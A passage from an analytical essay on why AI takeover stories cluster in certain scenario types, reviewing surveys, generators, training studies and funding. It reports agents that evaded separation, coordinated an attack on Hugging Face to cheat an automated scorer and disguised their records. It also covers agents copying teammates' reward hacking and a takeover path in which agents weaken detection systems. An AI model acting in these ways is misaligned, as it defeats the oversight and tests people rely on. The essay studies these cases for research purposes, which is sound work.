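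Disguising the scenario could help separate these causes. The prompt might describe twenty trading houses that suddenly become better than everyone else at everything, each secretly wanting something its founders did not intend. If one house still defeats the others in most stories, the instability probably comes from the situation itself. If the houses share power instead, the original result is more likely due to habit. Stories about trading houses have their own stock plots, so researchers should try several disguises.

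### Generating blind and filtering afterward

For *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026) needed more than a thousand varied scenarios to test whether AI models deceive people or evade control. They never gave their generator the scenarios it had already produced, because they expected that doing so would lead to minor variations on the same ideas.

A separate critic compares each draft with a bank of accepted scenarios. It measures how similar the texts are in meaning and looks for tags that mark recurring plot devices, such as monitoring that happens to be offline or a supervisor who asks for something unethical. A scenario set in a hospital and one set in a bank may look different but rely on the same device. The critic returns rejected drafts for revision, gives reasons, and can suggest a setting that no accepted scenario has used.

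The same method could list the distinct plots in each cell, which matters for the cell's total probability. If 500 blind drafts gave 40 distinct plots for a dense cell and 35 for a sparse one, a lack of possible plots would be a poor explanation for the difference in density. A result of 40 and 4 would be harder to interpret, because the model was trained on many examples of the first kind of takeover and few of the second.

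Researchers would have to keep the rejected drafts to see what the model tends to write. Filtering removes more stories from crowded groups than from others, so the accepted set looks evenly spread even if the drafts were not. Filtering also can't add a plot that the model never produces.

### Searching for chains of events

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) generates scenarios with a logic solver, which, unlike a language model, is not trained on stories. The solver works from a list of actors, their aims, and the actions open to them. Each action has conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that follow. The analyst chooses which outcomes distinguish one future from another and sets a maximum number of events. The solver then returns one chain of events for every combination of outcomes it can reach, without ranking the chains by likelihood.

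The rules exclude chains that make no sense as stories. Each action must serve the actor's aims, respond to something another actor did to it, or prepare for a later action that does one of these. Cross-impact balance, by contrast, checks only whether a final combination is internally consistent, not whether any sequence of events leads to it.

Abdelwahed and colleagues tried this on relations between China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States as they stood on January 1, 2021. In scenarios of up to five events, the solver put five of the 15 pairs of countries at war at least once. Three of those five pairs, and none of the other ten, fought within the next five years: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. Five pairs picked at random would include all three wars about 2 percent of the time.

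But the starting data already listed three pairs as hostile, and those alone included two of the three wars. The team also built the model after the wars had begun and presents the comparison as an illustration, not a standalone test.

For AI takeovers, the actions might include a system copying itself to rented servers, a company ignoring a warning, or two systems agreeing to share control. The solver would show which cells it can reach in, for example, ten events. It could also handle the three-way conflict that a cross-impact matrix misses. The analyst could add a rule that a company without competitive pressure keeps using AI only as long as there have been no serious accidents. The solver would then accept a slow takeover with weak pressure and few warning signs, but reject one with weak pressure and many warning signs.

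A cell isn't likely just because a chain of events reaches it, and the length of the chain depends on how finely the analyst divides the events. Seizing a power grid, for example, could count as one action or five. The limit on events also matters, since raising it from five to seven increased the number of combinations of wars from 8 to 11.

The solver also can't use an action that the analyst left out. In a second study, on shipping routes, the solver could not show cargo crossing Panama by rail during the 2024 drought, because the study's model did not include that action. An analyst who has read mostly brain-in-a-box stories might leave out the actions that a multipolar takeover needs. Having a language model write the list of actions would bring back the original problem.

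### Simulated expert panels

Filling in a cross-impact matrix takes a lot of work. The climate study required 1,404 judgments. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) had one language model play five experts on Germany's energy transition, covering policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the international context. The simulated experts chose 15 factors with three possible states each, argued about how the factors affect one another, and agreed on a score and a confidence level for each of the 1,890 influences.

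Ross and Ross ran 10,000 simulations in which they varied the scores, with larger changes where the panel was less confident. They also kept the full transcripts, more than 250,000 words, so a reader can look up the argument behind any score. Few human panels leave such a record. With similar transcripts for takeover scenarios, a reader could check whether the panel justified "fast takeoff leads to one winner" with economics or with the plot of a famous story.

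However, the transcript may not show the real reason for a score, and five characters played by one model are not five independent experts. Ross and Ross told the panel to disagree and not to converge too quickly, but Dong and Yakura's results suggest that simulated people differ less than the people they represent. Ross and Ross mention using a different model for each expert, which might help a little, though Kauk's 241 models also gave very similar answers.

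Researchers could check the method on the climate scenarios before using it on takeovers. They could have a simulated panel score the same 13 factors that the human experts scored, then compare which combinations pass. The comparison would be most useful for the mixed pathways, such as clean energy with bad governance. If the simulated panel rejected combinations that the human experts' scores allowed, its rejection of an empty takeover cell would be weak evidence that the cell is implausible. A good match would be less conclusive than a mismatch, because the model may have read the published climate results.

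### Training without the stories

The most direct test is to remove the stories from a model's training data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Alignment Pretraining* to find out whether training on text about badly behaved AI makes a model more likely to behave badly. They trained small language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For one model, they used a filter to remove most discussion of AI, as well as negative depictions of intelligent nonhumans, such as the murderous computer HAL 9000. The filter flagged about 9 percent of the data, which they replaced with other text.

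The models then answered thousands of questions about what an AI would do in a difficult situation, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. One question, taken from *AI 2027*, was whether an AI designing its successor should make it loyal to the developers or to the AI's own goals.

| Training data | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
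| Ordinary text plus synthetic documents about misaligned AI | 51% |
| Ordinary text plus synthetic documents about aligned AI | 9% |

Removing the discussion of AI lowered the rate from 40 to 22 percent on a second set of questions, for which the team had written no synthetic documents. Training text about AI therefore affects how a model predicts an AI will behave. This supports the worry that free output partly reflects what people have written.

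Some of the remaining 31 percent could be guesses rather than a product of the model's own understanding of the world, because a model that picked at random would make the misaligned choice half the time. Tice and colleagues measured choices between two options, not scenarios, and their models were too small for more realistic tests. Their filter removed discussion of AI in general, so the result doesn't show how much takeover stories contributed.

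In a version for the takeover question, researchers would train two models on the same data, but remove the takeover stories from one model's copy. Both models would need a basic understanding of AI, which the filter used by Tice and colleagues was meant to preserve. The researchers would then ask each model for takeover stories and sort the stories into cells. In the example of 32 and 8, the plausibility explanation predicts that about 80 percent of each model's stories will fall in the dense cell. The social explanation and copying both predict that this figure will drop toward 50 percent for the model trained without takeover stories.

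A fall in clustering would be more informative than no change. The filtered model's training data would still include novels in which a lone villain nearly conquers the world, and these might lead it to write about a single dominant AI. The data would also include accounts of monopolies and arms races, which are legitimate evidence about whether one system would win. If the clustering persisted, either kind of material could be the cause.

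Sample size is also a problem. If stories from the same model had a correlation of 0.3, a hundred of them would count as only about three independent stories, so researchers would need several pairs of models. Each training run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on a high-end AI chip, and they could not afford to repeat runs to see how much the results vary by chance.

Adding stories would be easier than removing them. Tice and colleagues found that synthetic documents had most of their effect even when added only in the last tenth of training or later. Researchers could train an existing model a little further on increasing numbers of new stories about fast, multipolar takeovers. If a modest number of stories shifted half of the model's free output to such takeovers, counts of machine-written stories would be weak evidence of plausibility. The counts might have some value if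 the model still wrote mostly about the types of takeover that are already common. However, the documents about misaligned AI in Tice and colleagues' study changed answers only on the questions they were written for, so new stories might have an equally narrow effect.

Training a model only on old text would exclude the modern stories without a special filter. Wilkens mentions a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on English text published before 1931, though keeping later material out is difficult in practice. Such text doesn't describe modern computers, so researchers would have to explain what an AI system is, and the explanation might suggest a plot. The text may also include a takeover story, since Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which robots wipe out humanity, appeared in English in 1923.

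## Evidence that would favor the social explanation

Surveys, consistency checks and commissioned stories produce new data, but the history of published stories is also evidence, because the two explanations predict different times for new kinds of story to appear. If a cell is sparse because such takeovers are unlikely, it should fill when people learn something that makes them look more likely, whereas a cell that is sparse because of a low writing rate should fill when different people start writing or paying for stories.

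The table lists five observations about which the explanations make different predictions. The last column gives a rough likelihood ratio in favor of the social explanation if the result in the third column occurs. These ratios are judgments, since nobody has measured them.

| Observation | If plausibility explains the gaps | If writing rates explain them | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a sparse cell fills | After new evidence about AI | After new authors, funders or outlets arrive | Weak, about 1.5 to 1 |
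| What informed outsiders write | Stories in the same cells | Stories in different cells | Fairly strong, about 4 to 1 |
| Where the stories come from | Many separate origins | A few originals | Very weak, about 1.2 to 1 |
| What authors leave unpublished | The same kinds of scenario | Other kinds of scenario | Fairly strong, about 4 to 1 |
| What happens after a refutation | The scenario loses popularity | It stays popular | Moderate, about 3 to 1 |

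Timing gets little weight because new evidence and new authors tend to arrive together. When AI makes rapid progress, more people start working on it, and some of them write scenarios. Suppose new authors join the field in two years out of three. If they made no difference, about 67 percent of the cells that fill would still do so in a year with new authors. If cells needed new authors to fill, all of them would, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.5. A cell that filled without new evidence would count for more, but such cases are rare when the technology changes every few months.

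Differences between the scenarios that different professions write are harder to explain if everyone is describing the likeliest takeovers. The outsiders need to understand AI, because an incoherent story in an empty cell shows only that its writer made a mistake.

Unpublished scenarios are useful to compare with published ones because the same person wrote both with the same knowledge. Authors may have held some back because the ideas were weak, though, which limits how much the comparison can show. Finding that scenarios descend from a few originals would be very weak evidence, since people copy plausible ideas as well as fashionable ones. A refutation of a scenario would be informative if both sides accepted it, but they rarely do.

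It would be a mistake to multiply the five ratios together. A single close-knit community could produce several of these results at once.

### The new scenarios of 2016 to 2020

The researchers who ran the 2020 survey noted in 2021 that almost all the alternatives to "Superintelligence" had become salient only in the previous four years or so. The survey referred respondents to a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky for more detail on misuse and to a 2018 research agenda by Allan Dafoe for more on war. Christiano published both parts of *What failure looks like* in 2019.

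Some of the evidence was new. A computer program beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and language models improved steadily as developers trained larger ones. Several companies made progress in many small steps, which made a sudden jump by one secretive project look less likely.

As a group, the authors were also fairly new to the subject. Karnofsky ran the funder Open Philanthropy, which had recently made AI risk a priority. Dafoe is a political scientist, and Christiano was doing machine learning research at OpenAI. Each wrote about the kind of danger one might expect given their job, although Christiano's stories are as much about institutions as about machine learning.

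*A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) described the change while it was happening. Three steps of Bostrom's argument relied on a sudden jump in capabilities. Without a jump, one system would have trouble getting far ahead of all the others, people could correct bad goals by trial and error, and weaker systems would probably reveal their intentions before a stronger one could hide its own. Some of the newer arguments dropped the jump but kept the worry about misaligned goals. Others, about misuse, war, and competition that erodes human values, needed neither a jump nor misaligned goals. Most of the newer arguments were less detailed than the ones they replaced.

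Defenders of the plausibility explanation can reply that progress in machine learning changed which scenarios were plausible. This reply works quite well for slow takeovers. The economist Robin Hanson had already argued for gradual, widely shared progress in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, so the idea was available, but it may have become convincing only after the results of the following decade.

The reply works less well for war and misuse, because people could suspect that governments might fight with AI or that criminals might abuse it without ever seeing a large neural network. One reader of Adamczewski's post commented that some people in 2010 surely thought misuse was the main risk, and that the change was that such people were now "inside the fence more than before". This is a very pure form of the social explanation, because in this account the belief had existed all along and only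 the boundary of the group moved. But war and misuse are not takeovers, so this part of the change is evidence about related catastrophes and not about any cell in the scenario space.

A better test is whether the field's original members changed their minds or newcomers outnumbered them. Suppose 16 of a field's 20 members favor fast takeover scenarios, and ten years later 30 of its 60 members do. If 16 of the original 20 still favor them, the newcomers account for the whole change. If only 10 of the original 20 do, support among the original members has fallen as far as in the whole field, from 80% to 50%.

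Most survey respondents had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since entering the field. This favors new evidence over new authors as the explanation, but only modestly, because respondents may have been reacting to new stories or their colleagues' opinions rather than to results in machine learning. The survey team also noted that some might now expect another catastrophe to happen first, without finding the old scenario any less believable.

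### Gradual disempowerment in 2025

The second, more recent case is gradual disempowerment. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) posted a paper on it in January 2025 and later published a version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, at one of the main machine learning conferences. The idea soon had a name that most people in the field recognized.

The idea of gradual disempowerment had precedents. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that as machines became more efficient, the catastrophe of their dominance would come "nearer and nearer". Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch* described competition gradually eroding everything people value. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* traces the scenario back to Christiano's story of humanity "going out with a whimper".

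The paper's six authors were not all new to the subject either. David Krueger had written a long research agenda on AI and human extinction with Critch in 2020. The argument had lacked a careful, citable paper. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he had tried to make a version of the argument for a while "with little success", and he headed his discussion of the paper "We Finally Have a Good Paper". One commenter was also pleased to have something to point to. This looks like a change in the writing rate, because the paper made the argument respectable and easy to cite without making it much more likely to be true.

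Here too, the reply is that the technology had changed. In 2019, gradually handing society over to AI was speculation about software that did not exist. By 2025, hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots, and companies were giving AI systems work that employees used to do, so readers could see the first step of the scenario happening. The central argument, that institutions will stop serving people once they no longer need human work, does not depend on any discovery made after 2019, but more readers now had a reason to take it seriously.

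However, faster AI progress makes every kind of takeover look closer. It would explain why gradual stories gained ground only if it made gradual takeovers more likely relative to other kinds. *AI 2027* and the story of Sable also came out in 2025, and both describe much faster takeovers. If the same progress led some writers to slow, multipolar stories and others to fast, unipolar ones, it can't alone explain which kind each writer chose.

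Several gradual scenarios appeared within a short time, which might suggest that many people had noticed the same thing independently. Jedlička lists four accounts from 2025. One, by Krook, refers directly to the gradual hypothesis, so it was not an independent discovery. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account probably was independent, since a first version appeared in January 2024, a year before the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. Kasirzadeh is a philosopher, so this separate origin is consistent with both a change in the evidence and people from a different profession joining the field.

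The case is also weaker evidence than it seems, because gradual disempowerment joined the cell that already held the most scenarios in 2021, and the three variables don't capture its most original feature.

### What research says about the community

If the same few institutions pay for takeover stories, and the writers read the same books, it is easy to imagine that they share a preference. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the AI safety community maintains itself. They call it an epistemic community, meaning a group with common values and ways of producing knowledge, and they examined four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

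*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) illustrates the usual path into the AI safety community with an imaginary student. The student joins a university group that reads books like *Superintelligence*, finds forums that debate the future of AI, takes a job building language models, and reads safety papers from the forums in the evening. The paper reports close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, with a risk of monoculture. This descriptive study shows how a preference for certain stories could spread, but it does not compare the stories of people inside and outside the community.

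Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem and left behind academia's drawbacks, and perhaps some of its strengths. This does not necessarily reduce the variety of stories, since Critch could post Production Web on a forum, whereas a journal might have rejected it as too speculative. But forum readers decide by their votes and comments which stories become well known.

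In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) analyzed collaboration across 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords to sort the papers into AI safety, which covers existential risk and deceptive systems, and AI ethics, which covers present harms such as discrimination. They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field, and that 5 percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between the two fields.

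The divide isn't as deep as this suggests. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 percent had a record that mixed the two subjects. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints and blog posts, where most takeover stories first appeared, so the people who wrote those stories may be more or less isolated than the conference authors. Still, people who study how companies and governments misuse technology seem to have few occasions to write a takeover story with people who study misaligned systems.

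It also matters whether the community in question is AI safety researchers in general or the people who write takeover stories. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviewed research on AI safety and found a broad range of motivations, many of them engineers' ordinary concerns about reliability. Most safety researchers have presumably never written a takeover story. The people who have are a much smaller group, and no one appears to have studied them separately.

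### Money

*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, names four grantmakers: Coefficient Giving, CAIF, SFF and UK AISI. Coefficient Giving is the new name of Open Philanthropy, the funder at the center of one of the two main schools of takeover stories. But CAIF, the Cooperative AI Foundation, specializes in how AI systems interact, so its grants should encourage multipolar stories if they have any influence. UK AISI is a government body. So a short list of funders doesn't prove that they all want the same thing.

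Funders can also affect what people write without rejecting anything. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a call for proposals on technical topics signals which methods the funder values, which discourages researchers from proposing studies of people. These unwritten proposals leave no record, just like abandoned takeover stories. Cost adds to the effect, since a computational paper can cost less than $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands. Takeover stories may have a milder version of this problem, because one person who understands AI can write about a system escaping from a laboratory, but a convincing account of AI slowly absorbing an economy might need an economist, a lawyer and a historian.

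To show that funding changes the scenarios, researchers would need a case in which funding changed for reasons unrelated to AI. This happened in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt and the FTX Future Fund collapsed with it. The bankruptcy provided no evidence about how likely a takeover was, but it ended a fund whose grants Ahmed and colleagues describe as having strengthened and expanded the community.

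OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, which also changed people's beliefs. But ChatGPT was available to everyone, while only some writers lost a grant. If half of the grantees' stories were about fast takeovers before the bankruptcy and a quarter afterward, while the share among other writers stayed at half, the funder's preferences would be a likely cause. Nobody seems to have made this comparison, and there may be too few stories for it to work. The fund also may not have wanted conformity, since shortly before the bankruptcy it had offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for essays that would change its own estimates of AI risk.

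### Shared reading or shared expertise

A common view within a community may be correct. Nearly all geologists accept that continents move, and the fact that they learned it from similar textbooks is no argument against plate tectonics. People who have spent years thinking about takeovers may likewise agree because they have all noticed the same flaws in the missing scenarios.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and found that their beliefs formed two clusters. Experts in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, while those in the other saw advanced AI as more like an agent that will develop its own drives. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas. Many takeover stories depend on instrumental convergence, the prediction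 that AI systems with very different goals will all tend to seek things like self-preservation, but 63 percent of all respondents had never heard of it or knew only the term.

The link between familiarity with the arguments and worry fits the idea of shared expertise, because those who know the arguments find them convincing, but it fits selection equally well. Suppose 100 people hear the arguments and 30 are persuaded. If those 30 go on to study the subject while most of the others forget about it, a later survey will find that people who know more about the subject worry more, even if the arguments are bad. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship program, so they had probably read much the same material.

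Following people from before they first read about AI risk would help to separate social influence from shared expertise. If they come to expect whatever their first teacher expected, the social explanation is the better one. Shared expertise becomes the better explanation if engineers, economists and soldiers who start from different views and study the arguments in different places all end up expecting the same kinds of takeover.

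The two clusters suggest one reason for the lack of stories about non-agentic AI. People who think AI will remain a tool mostly think it will remain under control, so they have no takeover to describe, while those who expect a takeover also expect agents. Neither group has to be biased for this to happen.

### Outsiders

The stronger test is to look at what people from other fields write, but there are only scattered examples. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 papers and found few interdisciplinary perspectives. But they searched for these papers in September 2024, before most of the recent work on gradual scenarios was published.

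Jedlička, who works at a philosophy institute and draws on sociology, comes closest to showing what an outsider would add. In Jedlička's view, even writers who brought society into their scenarios borrowed mainly from the tradition that treats society as a set of connected systems, and neglected theories that emphasize conflict and people's ability to act. Jedlička lists processes that could redirect a takeover partway through. Opponents of AI may organize and its supporters may organize against them, countries may adopt AI at very different speeds, and people may grow attached to AI systems or rebel against being pushed to use them.

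Each of these suggests stories that hardly exist. A takeover could succeed in twenty countries and fail in the rest, or reverse for ten years after a wave of strikes. These stories would not fill the empty cell for fast, multipolar, inner-misaligned takeovers, because they need new variables, such as how much people resist and whether the process can be reversed. So far, outsiders have mostly shown that the scenario space is too small. That supports the social explanation in a general way, since a community with more sociologists would probably have chosen different variables. However, this evidence comes from only one critic, whose job is to find omissions.

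### Originals and drafts

The table cell with the most stories is the one for slow, multipolar, outer-misaligned takeovers. Its five stories all come from Christiano, Critch or their successors. Christiano wrote two of them. Critch wrote Production Web and, with Tsimerman, the story in which robots let agriculture lapse. The fifth is gradual disempowerment, which readers trace back to Christiano and which was co-written by a previous collaborator of Critch.

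If stories derived from the same source are counted once, the cell has two independent stories, hardly more than its neighbors. This weakens the case that the cell is crowded because many people separately found such takeovers likely. But it only weakly supports the social explanation, since others may have followed Christiano and Critch because they were right.

Unpublished material would be more revealing. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts and asked them to give their own views without deferring to others. It found the field more divided on many important questions than an outsider might infer. The catch-all answers in the 2020 survey also show that some researchers had in mind scenarios that had not been written up publicly. Both results suggest that people's beliefs vary more than their stories, but neither shows how many of the unwritten ideas are takeovers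 from sparse cells.

Girod could trace the influence of governments on climate scenarios because the drafts survived. Drafts of work on AI risk often survive too, since authors tend to share them as online documents before publishing. Adamczewski thanked 13 people for help with earlier versions, and one commenter guessed that there had been many private discussions of the post. Researchers could ask authors for such drafts, any outlines they abandoned, and their reasons for abandoning them.

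For example, suppose the 32 dense and 8 sparse stories in the earlier example came from writers who also had 20 unpublished outlines of each kind. They would then have thought of 52 dense scenarios and published 62 percent of them, and thought of 28 sparse ones and published 29 percent. The decision to publish would account for a factor of about 2.2 in the fourfold gap. The remaining factor of about 1.9 would come from the mix of scenarios the writers thought of, which could reflect plausibility or the books they had read.

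### Has any scenario survived a refutation?

The best candidate is the assumption of a sudden, unexplained jump in capabilities, because the scenario built on it appears to have stayed popular after losing its support. Many researchers had turned away from the assumption by 2020, yet stories of one AI system quickly defeating humanity were prominent again in 2025.

But nobody had refuted it, and *AI 2027* keeps the ending without relying on the jump that critics had attacked.

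In the simplest brain-in-a-box story, the first highly capable system appears in a world that barely uses AI, which can no longer happen. *AI 2027* instead begins in a world where AI assistants are already common. This slightly favors the plausibility explanation, because writers noticed the change and adjusted. If new stories still relied on a world without AI, that would favor the social explanation.

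### Comparing the stories with real incidents

Real incidents, unlike scenarios, don't depend on what anyone wanted to write. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) on computer security problems, a large group of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had unintentionally been given impossible tasks. They mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could cheat to pass.

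In the scenario space, the attack most resembles the multipolar cells with outer misalignment. There were many agents, and they sought a passing score instead of a real solution. Takeoff speed does not apply, because the agents organized within days but their underlying capabilities did not jump.

Even the label "multipolar" is debatable. The agents were copies of a handful of models, all running inside one company, and a single agent sent about a tenth of the assignments on the message board while it was active. They could be described as a thousand systems or as one system with a thousand parts. This question doesn't arise in most of the well-known stories, because they feature either one dominant machine or many systems with different owners.

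Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, listed five mistaken expectations in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. For example, Cotra had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately and were after the answers to their tasks. Cotra had not expected agents to risk failing their own tasks to help the group, or to work on disguising the records of their actions. If a professional AI risk researcher got this much wrong about an incident, the familiar stories may be a poor guide to how AI systems misbehave. However, these were expectations about one event, based on early reports, not predictions of how a takeover would go.

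In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking the rules. Of the agents who saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94 percent cheated too, versus 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbors, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

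This also resembles a multipolar takeover, but it doesn't fit the misalignment variable well, because outer and inner misalignment both arise in training. Vaid's agents ran on finished models that did not change during the experiment, and many agents that would have behaved well alone behaved badly around others. A takeover in which bad behavior spreads between systems after training would be a different kind of scenario, and it is hard to find one among the well-known scenarios.

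One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied the cheating, and none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem. An experiment designed to study contagion between agents also can't show how common contagion is compared with other problems.

Both cases suggest that writers have paid too little attention to large groups of similar agents that influence one another. This favors the social explanation a little, perhaps by 1.5 to 1. But it has almost no bearing on most of the empty cells, and the neglect may only reflect that the stories came before the technology. In 2014, few people could have pictured a thousand copies of a language model sharing a message board.

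### Why incidents are a biased sample too

Like written scenarios, recorded incidents are a selected sample. An incident enters the record only if it happens where somebody is looking, somebody notices it, and a company or investigator publishes it.

Incidents that leave more evidence are easier to notice. Suppose ten large groups of agents and ten single agents misbehave, and investigators catch 80 percent of the groups but only 20 percent of the single agents, because the groups leave thousands of messages behind. The record will show eight group incidents and two single-agent incidents, although the two kinds were equally common. Cotra warns that future groups could hide the evidence better than this group did, which was trying to fool an automated scorer and not human investigators.

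Companies also influence what becomes public, and outsiders will learn less about incidents at companies that cooperate less. OpenAI gave the investigators wide access but could remove non-public information from their report. METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where noted in the report. It also acknowledges a concern that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It says this concern affected some judgment calls in drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions.

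Some kinds of takeover would produce hardly any incidents. A break-in has a date and a victim, but if a city council gradually stops overruling its planning software, nothing happens on any particular day that a newspaper could report. A list of incidents will therefore favor sudden events over gradual ones, much as good-story bias does, even if gradual loss of control is the greater danger.

No incident so far has been a takeover. The agents that attacked Hugging Face never made the most consequential decisions about anything beyond their own tests. Small failures can have a different mix of causes from large ones. For example, most minor car accidents happen at low speed, often in parking lots, but parking is not the main cause of road deaths.

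Cotra nevertheless thinks that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to a full takeover. In Cotra's scenario, agents first set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and weaken the systems meant to detect it. They then bring in newer models and gain control of the company as people delegate more of its work to AI. By then, governments and armies may depend on the same systems. The incident makes the beginning of this scenario more believable, but the later steps are still hypothetical and need as much scrutiny as any other scenario.

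The attack provides an unusually good test of timing because the public evidence changed within a few weeks in the summer of 2026, while the people who write takeover stories stayed mostly the same. Researchers could compare what each writer published in the two years before the attack with what they published in the two years after it. If established writers who had always favored a single superintelligence start writing about groups of cooperating agents, that would show that new evidence can fill a neglected cell without new authors. If they keep to their old plots and only newcomers write about such groups, that would favor the social explanation. A surge of such stories in the first few months would be weaker evidence, because people write about dramatic news whether or not it has changed their minds.
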